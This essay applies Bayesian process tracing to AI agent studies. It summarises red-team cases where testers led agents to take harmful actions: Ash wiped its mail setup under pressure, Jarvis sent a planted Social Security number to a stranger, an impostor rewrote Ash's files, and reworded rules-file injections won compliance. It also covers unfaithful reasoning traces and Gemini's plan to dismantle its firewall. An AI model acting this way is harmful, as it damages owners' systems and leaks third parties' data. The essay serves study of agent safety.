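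But the agent wrote the posts from the diary. Once the diary entry exists, a retelling is about as likely under the conversation account as under the waking account, so each post has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the posterior should stay at 60 per cent. A post would count as separate evidence only if it contained something the diary did not, such as a dated extract from the log.

Fairfield and Charman describe the same problem with human sources. An informant tells a researcher a story in December, and the researcher later finds a newspaper article from May that reports it. The informant may have read the article, so the two are weaker evidence than two independent witnesses would be. They recommend asking how probable each new piece of evidence is, given the hypothesis and the evidence already counted. When two officials who had presumably discussed a reform gave similar explanations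 of it, Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one piece of evidence.

Deployed agents share sources in more ways than officials do. They read one another's messages, and some run on the same model, as sami and uro did. If both wrote about waking as a new self, they might agree because of the model and not because of anything that happened to either agent.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend treating testimony as evidence that a source said something, instead of first deciding whether it is true. A presidential adviser who says that a public appeal won over Congress may be telling the truth, but he would have reason to say the same if bribes had won it over. Similarly, an agent that writes about its life for paying readers may describe a revelation in the night whether or not anything changed that night.

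### Predictions written down beforehand

Under Bayes' rule, it doesn't matter when somebody thought of a hypothesis. If the greeting is three times as likely under the waking account as under the alternative, it supports the waking account equally whether the investigator thought of that account before or after reading the greeting. In practice, someone who has already read the greeting will struggle to judge how likely it was, and will tend to find it unsurprising under the account she favours. Making predictions before reading the greeting protects the estimate from this bias.

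Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, collected such predictions. They gave agents running on OpenClaw the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The papers' own authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Before sharing any results, the team surveyed twelve of its collaborators, who knew how the agents were set up but not the research questions.

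The collaborators gave a median probability of 30 per cent that a paper would earn a weak accept or better, and the authors rejected both papers. Ten of the twelve expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did, dropping hypotheses after small, weak experiments. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agent to get stuck in a loop it could not resolve, but the agents completed all the engineering steps. The failed forecast is useful because it shows that the agents' engineering competence surprised people who study them, many of whom, without the survey, might have remembered expecting it.

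The same forecast shows why a prediction needs a scoring rule. The agents did meet one error they could not fix, a bug in OpenClaw that crashed their sessions until the researchers patched it. Kirgis and colleagues still judged the forecast too pessimistic, but a stricter scorer might have sided with the nine. Judging whether the agents had gamed the task raised a similar difficulty. The researchers found no significant "reward hacking", by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting work to make a result more compelling. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result came close to it.

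Correctly predicting an outcome also does little to identify its cause. Most respondents expected the agents to fail because they lacked creativity and judgment, and the reviewers' complaints were consistent with this. But Kirgis and colleagues report that the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or stuck with an early approach, since any of the three would lead to a rejected paper. A prediction helps to distinguish between explanations when it should hold under one and not under another.

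Two-thirds of respondents said that limitations of the software around the model might explain a failed run. If this rival explanation is right, an agent on different software should do better. The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw many of the same failures. This is evidence against blaming OpenClaw, the original software, though the team did only one run and changed the model as well as the software.

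Researchers running a deployment could make similar forecasts whenever they change something. For example, before lengthening sami's heartbeat interval, they could have written down how likely sami was to rewrite SOUL.md within two days, both with the change and without it.

### Responses that match, and perturbations that change nothing

A response whose content matches the perturbation is strong evidence that the perturbation caused it if the match would be unlikely otherwise. A greeting to a newly woken self would suit any agent without memory, so it is weak evidence. A line about being woken every five minutes and spending $0.85 on going back to sleep would be a much more specific match.

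Even that line would mainly show where the agent got its words. Something else might have led it to rewrite the file, and it might have drawn on the wakings only because they were the most striking thing in its notes. A match is stronger evidence that the response would not have happened without the intervention when the response is itself unusual, like the browser game that sami built after a reader asked for one.

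The investigator should also look for occasions when the supposed cause was present but the response did not follow. Fairfield and Charman analyse a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich with the right-wing opposition's consent. Fairfield had argued that the opposition consented because the president publicly challenged it over inequality. A rival explanation was that Chile's party institutions encourage consensus. But informants from the governing coalition said that it had considered the same measure in several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted. The institutions had not changed, so if they explained the consent in 2005, they should have produced it earlier. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the institutional one.

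The same evidence barely affected another rival explanation, that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose from the reform by 2005. Fairfield and Charman gave the evidence a ratio of about 2 to 1, because this cause had grown stronger over the years and might have been too weak to produce a response on the earlier occasions. The lack of a response is strong evidence against a cause only if that cause was fully present at the time.

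The agent sami did not rewrite SOUL.md during any of its first 40 or so wakings, but this is weak evidence against the waking account because it may have had too little budget left to do so. Later periods would make a better test. Masumori and colleagues eventually let the agents set their own heartbeat intervals, so the records may contain other stretches of frequent waking. Suppose there were ten such stretches and an agent rewrote its self-description within two days of three of them. If agents also made such rewrites in 30 per cent of ordinary two-day periods, frequent waking would have made no apparent difference.

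Kirgis and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to argue that the OpenClaw bug did not explain their results. Each crash forced a reset, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context. One run had 14 resets and the other had five, yet the researchers saw no difference in the papers' quality or in how the agents failed. The comparison is limited because the runs tackled different questions, and because the run with 14 resets received the lowest possible score, 1 out of 6, while the other received 2.

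### Are the likelihoods only guesses?

The main objection to this arithmetic is that the analyst has to make up the probabilities. Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. In physics, a theory of the measuring instrument gives the probability of each reading, but no comparable procedure turns an interview or a diary entry into a probability. They accept that a precise number may hide a vague judgement, and that giving a range still means guessing where it starts and ends. The work is also slow. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform, with six pieces of evidence and three rival explanations, was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

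*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2021) questions the strong claims that supporters make for Bayesian reasoning in qualitative research, including the claim that it allows causal inference when researchers move back and forth between hypotheses and evidence. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends a much more positive view of what it can do.

The objection is stronger for AI agents than for politicians. A political scientist who estimates how likely an adviser is to lie can draw on long experience of advisers. Few people have watched agents run for weeks, and what they learned from one model may not apply to its successor. An investigator who assigns the greeting a probability of 0.2, assuming the conversation account is true, has little evidence for that number.

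Anyone who says that the greeting supports the waking account is assuming, with or without a number, that the greeting would have been less likely if that account were false. If they state that likelihood as 0.2, a critic can answer that it should be 0.4, and both can see that this figure is the source of their disagreement about the episode. Fairfield and Charman consider this one of the best uses of explicit numbers, and the numbers need not be exact for that purpose.

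Researchers can also check some of these guesses by experiment for agents, which nobody can do for the Chilean reform. They could start 200 copies of the agent with the notes from its wakings in memory, and tell each copy to update SOUL.md. Since the instruction would cause the edit, the wakings could affect only the wording. If 80 copies addressed a newly woken self, the sceptic's 0.4 would be about right, and the waking account would have a probability of 43 per cent. If only ten did, the sceptic's figure would fall to 0.05, the ratio for the greeting would be 12, and the probability of the waking account would rise to 86 per cent. The test would need the same version of the model, and the other five likelihoods would still be guesses.

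## Disturbances that researchers introduce themselves

Process tracing is hard when nobody knows exactly what reached the agent, or when. Researchers who introduce the disturbance themselves avoid part of this difficulty because they know its timing, wording and purpose. Shapira and colleagues did this in their two-week test of Ash and five other agents in February 2026, and reported eleven case studies and five attempts that did not go as the testers had expected.

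### One failure and an unknown number of tries

The team took its reasoning from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Showing that a system is safe takes a lot of evidence, but a single counterexample, such as Ash's reset of its mail, proves that a vulnerability exists. That proof holds however many other agents would have declined, but it doesn't show how often agents fail this way.

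If an agent gives way in a share p of attempts, testers who make n independent attempts will see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gives way once in 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts, and an agent that gives way half the time has about the same chance in three. Readers who see a failure but don't know the number of attempts cannot tell these two agents apart. Shapira and colleagues say that they went through numerous iterations and did not document every unsuccessful one. For example, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them found a way.

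Refusals are also weak evidence of how often an agent fails. Ash, the most heavily tested agent, refused at least 14 variants of a request that carried disguised instructions. Even if those were 14 independent trials, they would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 19 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On the study's home page, Shapira and colleagues call such refusals "safety behaviors" and say that calling them failed experiments gets the finding backwards. They give a sounder warning in the paper, that a failed attempt to cause a failure does not mean the failure can't happen.

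Some refusals also rested on poor reasoning. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they confirmed their view by asking Andy's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true.

### How Ash came to reset its mail

Natalie intervened several times before Ash wiped its local mail setup. She asked it to keep a secret, then to delete her email, then to reset the mail account, and she approved the reset twice. Ash itself had prompted the deletion request by announcing in a public Discord channel that it would reply only by email, which revealed that there was a secret.

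Her messages very probably caused the reset, but which of them mattered is less clear. When she first asked for the reset, Ash kept looking for other tools instead, which suggests that her later approvals made a difference. But Ash might have gone ahead without them once it had run out of other ideas.

The reason for the reset is less certain still. Shapira and colleagues describe Ash as protecting a secret and suggest a tension between obeying its owner and keeping a stranger's confidence, though they accept that the case does not establish one. A simpler explanation is that Ash did what an insistent person asked. The agents in this study carried out most requests from people who did not own them, even requests with no evident purpose. To test these explanations, someone could press an agent just as hard for a reset without mentioning a secret. If it complied as readily, the secret would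 not be needed to explain the reset.

Other people were also testing Ash during Natalie's exchange, which ran from 2 to 7 February according to the dates on the logs. On 5 and 6 February, in the same Discord channel, a researcher named Alex berated Ash for naming him in a public post and demanded that it delete its memory and leave the server. Ash removed names and other details from its memory files and agreed to leave, until its owner Chris told it to stay. On 6 February another researcher, Aditya, accused Ash of ignoring his privacy and then obtained a list of 124 emails from it. Ash wiped its mail on the 7th, after two days of pressure over privacy that included pressure to delete things. This may have made it readier to delete its mail. An investigator could check whether any of Alex's messages were still in the context when Ash ran the reset.

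The researchers had not fixed the outcome in advance either. They set out to test whether Ash would reveal the secret to Chris. When Ash did not, they counted the reset as the failure instead. Choosing the outcome afterwards is reasonable in a search for weaknesses, but it gives a tester many chances to find something that looks like a response.

### The number that Jarvis refused and then disclosed

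For another test, the team created a new agent, Jarvis, and told it that it worked for Danny, a fictional graphic designer. They planted invented details in Danny's mailbox, including a bank account and a Social Security number. Jarvis declined some of their requests to email this information, so they sent those messages themselves.

Aditya, who had no authority over Jarvis, introduced himself with a made-up project and an urgent deadline. He asked for a list of recent emails, and Jarvis listed six. He then asked for the contents and a summary of each, and Jarvis sent them with the Social Security number and bank account in full. When he asked Jarvis to check for omissions, it returned 18 conversations. Yet Jarvis had refused a direct request for the number, according to the case summary in Shapira and colleagues' paper.

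This comes closer to a controlled comparison than anything in Ash's case. The agent, the mailbox and the number were the same, and the owner made neither request. Jarvis refused the direct request but sent the whole message, so it neither gave strangers whatever they wanted nor reliably protected private details. Unless the difference was chance, something about the request or the conversation around it must have mattered.

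Several things still differed between the two requests. The direct request named the sensitive item, which may have prompted the refusal. The request for whole messages was an ordinary clerical task in which the number was incidental. By then Aditya had also supplied a project and a deadline, and Jarvis had already agreed to a smaller request. Any one of these differences could explain the disclosure on its own.

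The exact wording of the requests is also uncertain. The case summary describes the successful request as one to forward the full email, while the step-by-step account describes a request for contents and summaries and leaves out the direct refusal. On the home page, Shapira and colleagues write that Jarvis refused to "share" the emails and agreed to "forward" them. These descriptions imply different weaknesses. Jarvis may have reacted to the verb, or it may have failed to notice a number inside a long message.

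There was also only one published attempt of each kind. If Jarvis disclosed private details half the time regardless of the request, it would refuse the direct request and disclose the details in response to the other in one pair out of four.

### What the testers' control adds

One accidental case shows why it is useful to cause disturbances on purpose. Ash and another agent, Flux, appeared to be caught in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Someone reading only the agents' messages would have concluded that they had kept the exchange going by themselves.

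The team then tried four ways of deliberately producing a loop. In one attempt, Ash watched its files for about three minutes and stopped. In another, it started two background programs that would have run forever. When a researcher asked the two agents to compare notes, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Finally, a researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted, and they continued for about an hour before shutting down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Because the researchers knew what they had told the agents, they could tell that one standing instruction was enough to sustain an exchange for about an hour.

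A tester who controls the disturbance can also repeat it under other conditions. In the impersonation case, someone changed their Discord display name to match Chris's. In a channel where Ash had already grown suspicious of that person, it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. In a new private channel, without access to the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the same false name and let the impostor rewrite its files. The most obvious difference between the two attempts was what Ash had in its context, although the requests may not have been worded identically.

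The researchers kept unusually good records of these changes. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page on the study's website, covers 335 sessions and 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days. For the impersonation, it includes a copy of Ash's MEMORY.md from 4 February and two more from the attack, ten minutes apart. In the last copy, the agent's name has changed to Amber. An investigator can compare the impostor's instructions with the saved text to see which of them reached the file. The published account of OpenLife's trust ratings does not allow such a comparison. However, the 4 February copy was a week old by the time of the attack, and the page has no rewrite of MEMORY.md from the session in which Ash recovered its name.

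The team can also use the logs to correct its own account. Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* lists corrections proposed from a comparison of the paper with the logs, including a category for claims that the logs contradict. In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues wrote that Ash had blown up its mail server. The revised version refers to a local mail application, which is a much smaller loss.

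### What the testers did not hold fixed

Testers in this study changed their approach as they went. In one case, a researcher named Negev persuaded the agent Ash to keep a link in its memory file to a set of rules that Negev could edit. He then added instructions to the rules and reminded Ash to follow them. Ash refused about half the time, but Negev reworded the refused instructions, sometimes drawing on the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Shapira and colleagues conclude that compliance depended on an instruction's wording as well as its content.

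That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the wording made no difference. An agent that complied at random half the time would comply within five tries for 97 per cent of instructions. Since the tester stops when he succeeds, the last wording always seems to have caused the success. Negev could have checked this by presenting both the successful and the unsuccessful wordings several times each to copies of Ash that had seen neither.

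Adaptive testing is a good way to find weaknesses, because a real attacker would adapt too. But each new message depends on the agent's last reply, which makes it hard to identify which feature of an attack matters.

Comparisons between models are also difficult. All four Kimi K2.5 agents were on Chris's server and both Claude Opus 4.6 agents were on Andy's, so any difference in behaviour could also come from the servers or the people who set them up. Of the ten cases that Shapira and colleagues class as vulnerabilities, nine involve a Kimi agent and two involve a Claude agent (one involves both). These counts do not show that the Claude agents were safer, because the testers chose which agents to approach, and Ash alone appears in at least eight of the 16 cases.

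Two agents on the same model could also behave differently. On 3 February Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira, who shared a model and an owner, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The difference must have come from their earlier conversations, their separate machines or chance. A researcher who saw the same difference between one Kimi agent and one Claude agent could easily have attributed it to the models.

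The tests also affected one another. Doug read Mira's summary of what she had done and warned her that Natalie was probing them both. Mira announced that she would refuse such requests in future, though the team found no lasting entry about this in her memory files. After that, either agent might already distrust Natalie when she contacted it. Some agents also raised the possibility that they were being tested. Doug told the false Andy that if this was a test of whether he would fall for social engineering, he wouldn't. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a real stranger, so researchers who disturb an agent on purpose can end up measuring how it responds to them.

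The date of the software upgrade is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues give it as 10 February in the paper but 8 February in the timeline on their home page. Aditya tested Jarvis on 8 February, and the impersonation of Chris happened on 10 or 11 February. Whichever upgrade date is right, an important case happened within a day of the upgrade.

### Would better engineering remove the failure?

Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures from fundamental ones. A contingent failure comes from immature design or tools, and better engineering would probably fix it. A fundamental failure comes from the way agents built on language models work, and removing it may require a different architecture.

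Both labels are claims about what would have happened under different conditions. Calling Ash's reset contingent on the missing deletion tool implies that, with the tool, Ash would have deleted one email and left the rest alone. The paper reports no test of this, though one would have been easy to run. Chris had to reinstall the mail setup anyway, and he could have added a way to delete messages before Natalie repeated her requests.

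Showing that a failure is fundamental takes more evidence, because the failure would have to persist after every reasonable fix, and each case study tried only one configuration. The researchers instead argue from the design of language models, which receive instructions and data as the same kind of text and so can't reliably authenticate an instruction. This is a good reason to expect that some attack will always work, but it gives little indication of how often attacks succeed. Ash, for example, had this weakness throughout and still refused every variant of the disguised instructions.

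They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred. Adding the owner's permanent user ID to an agent's instructions would make impersonation harder on Discord, but other platforms may not have such an ID. Giving an agent a private workspace is an engineering task, but an agent that does not track who can see each channel may still post private material in public.

On the home page, Shapira and colleagues draw the line differently, separating failures that a sufficiently capable model would avoid from architectural ones that no model could avoid. Ash's public mention of the secret shows the difference. The paper treats the agent's poor grasp of who can see what as a deeper limitation, but by the home page's test, a better model might not make the mistake. Testing a newer model in the same setup, with the same tools, would help settle this.

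Some failures may also depend on the team's own choices. The researchers gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' channels, which OpenClaw's developers advise against, and gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line. The findings apply most directly to people who deploy agents in the same way.

Nobody appears to have rerun the tests of Ash or Jarvis in their original form, but several groups have since measured how often attacks on OpenClaw agents succeed. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, used the case studies to guide its data collectors, then measured failure rates under controlled conditions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) used accounts that the researchers controlled and a workspace with automatic backup and restore, so that they could undo the effects of one test before starting the next. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its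 Variants* (2026) found success rates of 50 to 100 per cent for most combinations in the early stages of an attack. Those stages consist of activities such as reconnaissance, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would go on to destroy its owner's mail setup.

### Two rescues of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Researchers can also intervene to help an agent. The AI Village is a long-running project in which language models share a chat and each have a computer with internet access. Its organisers intervened twice when one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seemed to be in distress.

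The 2025 rescue happened during a contest to run the most profitable online shop. Gemini reported an unresponsive button, missing files, a broken terminal and a broken browser, and on day 99 of the project it published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". AI Village later published Gemini's account with corrections from human editors, who found that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's errors. It had clicked in the wrong places, filled in fields incorrectly and blamed the system, although the software behind its terminal did have one real fault.

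Most of the half a dozen outages in Gemini's account were consequences of what Gemini had done, but an investigator who relied on that account would treat each one as a possible cause of the plea. The organisers might also have contributed by closing the chat early in the contest to outside humans, who could have pointed out the mistakes. Gemini had also emailed the helpdesk before publishing its plea, and then ignored the reply.

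On day 100, two of the organisers intervened. One found that Gemini was misusing the tool that locates items on the screen, and Gemini resumed work after a full restart of its computer. They also talked with it until it seemed to feel better. Gemini finished the contest with four sales and a profit of $22. The intervention can explain this result only to a limited extent because, as the editors point out, Gemini's shop was already open 13 days before the end.

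By 2026 Gemini's complaint had grown, and it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming proof that an intelligent adversary was operating through its system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the organisers this time asked the other agents to help over chat, and let them take control of Gemini's computer on request. Two Claude models suggested that Gemini might be mistaken. When Gemini announced that it would dismantle its firewall, two GPT models urged it to stop. Another agent told it that the adversary was imaginary, one proposed playing a game instead, and one asked everybody to stop crowding Gemini and wait. Nine minutes after the start, Gemini concluded that everything worked.

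| | Rescue by humans, 2025 | Rescue by other agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State before | Blamed broken tools; published a plea for help | Blamed a hostile adversary; wrote a manifesto |
| What helpers repaired | Restarted the whole computer | No reported repair |
| What helpers said | That it was clicking in the wrong places, along with reassurance | That there was no adversary, and that it should leave the firewall alone and stop using outdated tools |
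| State after | Working again and reportedly feeling better | Corrected memory a week later; accepted goals again, but no better at them |

In 2025 the organisers restarted the computer, explained the error and reassured Gemini at about the same time. The restart alone might have cleared a real fault. The explanation might have reduced the misclicks without a restart, and the reassurance might have ended the complaints but not the misclicks. A single recovery after all three cannot show how much each contributed.

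The 2026 occasion does not supply the missing comparison, reassurance without repair, because the other agents did more than reassure Gemini. They talked it out of dismantling its firewall, which might have created real faults, and persuaded it to stop using obsolete tools. Gemini then saw its computer working, which may have convinced it more than anything the others wrote. The two occasions also differed in the complaint, the helpers and a year of accumulated memory. To separate the effects of repair and reassurance, the organisers would need to restart the computer without comment on some occasions and offer only kind words on others.

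The conversation as a whole very probably changed what Gemini said that day. If Gemini gave up its theory unprompted once in every 40 hours of running, on average, the chance that it would do so during a particular nine-minute period would be about 0.4 per cent. The lasting effect is harder to judge. AI Village found the correction still in Gemini's memory a week later, but also reports that Gemini went straight back to struggling with its screen and began to describe everything as a bug.

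AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile covering the agent's record up to November 2026, gives a different cause and duration for the retraction. Its summary says Gemini retracted the theory when its own tests disproved it, and that the retraction "didn't hold for long". Another language model wrote that summary, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes. The profile also says Gemini was still blaming its tools before checking them months later, although some of its trouble with typing and the browser was real.

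## What logs, timing and agents' own accounts can establish

Before asking why an agent did something, an investigator has to show that the agent did it and what text it was working from. On Moltbook, the social network where Ash published its story, posts in late January 2026 about machine consciousness and a crustacean religion drew worldwide attention as the agents' own inventions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how security researchers and journalists then found that Moltbook had left its database open, so anybody could post as any agent. They also found that about 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents. A post under an agent's name might have come from the agent on its own schedule, from the agent on its owner's orders, or from a person who never ran a model.

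### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it shows | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The full context at each step | Whether a message or file reached the model | Crediting an influence to text the model never received |
| What started each turn | Whether a message, a heartbeat or a scheduled job woke the agent | Calling a prompted action spontaneous |
| Every tool call and its result | What the agent did and what it saw | Mistaking a claim of success for success |
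| Dated versions of memory files | When a line first appeared, and in which session | Treating a result of the response as its cause |
| Human messages in every channel, and commands typed on the machine | Who asked for what | Missing a request made out of public view |
| Versions of the model, framework and settings | What else changed that day | Blaming an email for the effect of an upgrade |
| Logins and use of credentials | Who or what posted under the agent's name | Attributing a person's post to the agent |

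The recorded context has to be the exact text the model received, because an investigator who reconstructs it later from other sources can get it wrong. For example, Masumori and colleagues merged each OpenLife agent's separate channel sessions into one continuous record and relabelled the speakers in the transcripts as "Self" and "Other". The Discord log would show neither change. Investigators also need saved tool results, because a web page can change after an agent reads it.

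The OpenLife team's records cover most of the table. The team does not mention a separate log of what people did to repair failures, although git would show any changes to code.

Outside researchers usually have none of these records. They can see what an account posted and when, so some have tried to infer from posting times alone whether a person was involved.

### Posting times as a sign of human prompting

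Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the coefficient is 0. If its posts come at completely random times, the coefficient approaches 1 as the number of posts grows.

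Scores below 0.5 count as a sign of autonomy, scores above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and scores in between as mixed. Li's longer analysis covers 226,938 posts over fourteen days and scores the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times. The other 82 per cent of accounts on the site had posted too little to score. Of the scored accounts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous range and 54.8 per cent in the human range.

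An agent can wake exactly on its heartbeat schedule and still score outside the autonomous range, because it decides at each waking whether to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, whatever it did before. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − q). An agent that posts at half of its wakings would score about 0.71, which Li would call mixed, although nobody prompted it. To score below 0.5, and so fall in the autonomous range, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them.

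Random timing can also look regular when there are few posts. An account that posts five times at random has a 13 to 20 per cent chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on which of two common formulas is used for the standard deviation. The 15.3 per cent that Li reports is within this range. With ten posts the chance is about 3 per cent or less, so Li's result means little without knowing how many posts the low-scoring accounts made.

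Li looked for support in other signals, such as promotional content and whether an account's owner had any followers on X. In the first, ten-day version of the analysis, these signals increased slightly as timing became more irregular, which Li treated as validation. In the longer version, the association almost disappeared (a Cramér's V of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1), and Li relied on a shutdown of the site for validation instead.

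The paper's best-known claim is that no viral topic began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li traced six topics to the first account that posted about each. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to score. But only 26.5 per cent of scored accounts in that version had regular timing, so a random sample of four would include no regular accounts 29 per cent of the time. The score also describes an account over several days and can't show whether a person prompted a particular post. Li adds that the absurd humour of the crustacean religion's founding post suggests a human author, but a language model can easily write in that style.

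### The shutdown as a test of the method

Moltbook went offline after the security breach. Its operators reset every agent's login token before it returned, so a person had to renew each agent's access by hand. Li found that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and took this as independent confirmation that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

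The result was partly inevitable, because no agent could return until a person renewed its token, and attentive owners would do that soonest. An attentive owner can renew a token within the hour and still leave the agent to decide what to post. At best, the test shows that irregular timing goes with attentive owners, not that those owners prompted the posts.

The outage could also have made returning accounts look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second before calculating the scores, but not the long gap that the shutdown caused. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with twenty normal gaps and one of 44 hours, its coefficient of variation would be above 1.4, and Li's thresholds would class it as human-prompted. Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap in its history, while accounts that never came back do not. Li also reports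 that, in shorter sliding windows, the share of accounts with regular timing peaked at 47.9 per cent after the restart. Li attributes this partly to newly registered agents, but windows that start after the restart also exclude the outage, which could have raised the share too.

The 36.9 per cent figure comes from the ten-day analysis, which scored 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, and the 54.8 per cent figure from the fourteen-day analysis, which required at least five. The minimum matters because an account with three posts has only two gaps between them. However erratic its timing, its coefficient can't exceed 1 with the population formula for the standard deviation, or 1.41 with the sample formula. Many accounts in the ten-day analysis therefore had little or no chance of counting as irregular. A longer period also allows more time for an account's posting pattern to change.

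Comparing 87.7 with 54.8 instead would not fix the problem, because the first figure comes from the older rules. Accounts that posted within hours of the restart had probably posted more than average anyway, which would raise their scores. A fairer test would score each account only on its posts before the shutdown and check whether irregular accounts returned sooner than regular ones with the same number of posts.

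Even the length of the shutdown is unclear. Li calls it 44 hours, but the times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Starting a day later would give 44 hours, and Li's introduction says the site went offline on 1 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected from the same site over 40 days and reports a burst of activity around 1 and 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li's own counts include 101 comments on 2 February from four very busy accounts. Either the outage was partial or some timestamps are wrong, and anyone using the shutdown as a natural experiment would need to find out which. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

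### Irregular timing as a sign of automation

Zerhoudi and colleagues took irregular timing the opposite way, as a sign of automation. They found it in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their collection period. The busiest account had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

Li uses only posts and drops gaps under one second, while Zerhoudi and colleagues include comments and keep the shortest gaps. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, publishes one post, and adds four comments ten seconds apart. The coefficient for its posts alone is 0, so the agent looks perfectly regular. Including the comments raises the coefficient to about 2, because each cycle then has four ten-second gaps and one of almost four hours. The papers also use different thresholds, so Li would classify an account that scores 0.8 as mixed, while Zerhoudi and colleagues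 would classify it as irregular.

Li scored every account that posted often enough and asked whether a person had interrupted its schedule, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues studied extreme cases and asked whether anyone could have read and considered each post before responding. More than a quarter of the gaps Zerhoudi and colleagues measured were under one second, which rules out a person typing each action.

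Li interprets bursts of comments in much the same way. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. The accounts were automated, but a person had decided to flood the site. Timing can show that a program carried out the actions, but not who chose them.

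The papers give different heartbeat intervals. Li says Moltbook told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 minutes. Both may be correct for different dates, because Moltbook changed its instruction files during these weeks. An agent that followed such a change exactly would also look irregular. For example, ten gaps of four hours followed by forty gaps of half an hour give a coefficient of variation of about 1.2.

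Fast replies are also weak evidence about any single agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the first comment on a post arrived after a median of 55 seconds, and infer that automated responders were active. But if only 1,500 agents each checked the site on a half-hourly heartbeat, one would arrive about every 1.2 seconds. These scheduled checks could produce a comment within a minute without any agent watching for new posts.

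### Messages that follow fifteen quiet minutes

Masumori and colleagues used a simpler timing rule to measure how often the OpenLife agents acted on their own initiative. They counted an agent's Discord message as a reaction if someone else had written in the previous fifteen minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. The spontaneous share grew until it made up most of the messages, which they interpret as a shift from reactive to spontaneous activity.

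This rule depends heavily on how busy the channels are. If messages from others arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance that a given fifteen-minute period contains none is:

P(quiet) = e^(−λ/4)

If messages arrive at random, the chance that none arrived in the previous 15 minutes is 8 per cent at ten messages an hour and 61 per cent at two. An agent that wrote at random times would therefore appear far more spontaneous after the traffic fell, even if its own behaviour had not changed.

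After the agents' basic income began on 9 May, the total number of messages dropped while the spontaneous share stayed high. Quieter channels could partly explain that high share. Falling traffic is less likely to explain the steep rise in spontaneous activity after the prompt changes of late April, since the agents became more active then.

The rule can also misclassify individual messages. If a person asks for research that takes half an hour, the agent's report counts as spontaneous. An answer to an hour-old message that the agent reads at its next heartbeat also counts as spontaneous. But an agent that raises a subject of its own in a busy channel counts as reacting. The rule also doesn't account for anything outside Discord, such as an email or the background process that sends the agent a reflective question.

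The researchers could estimate the size of the traffic effect by picking random moments on each day and checking how many followed fifteen quiet minutes. If 61 per cent of random moments and 65 per cent of the agent's messages did, the rule would reveal very little initiative. Instead of the rule, they could use their session transcripts, which show which turns began without an incoming message. They used those turns separately to test whether the agents' writing became more distinct. An investigator would still have to check the context for an older request before crediting the agent with the idea.

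### Agents' explanations, diaries and success reports

A log may also contain the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This text is useful because it comes before the outcome, but an influence can change what a model does without appearing in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When adding the hint switched a model to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

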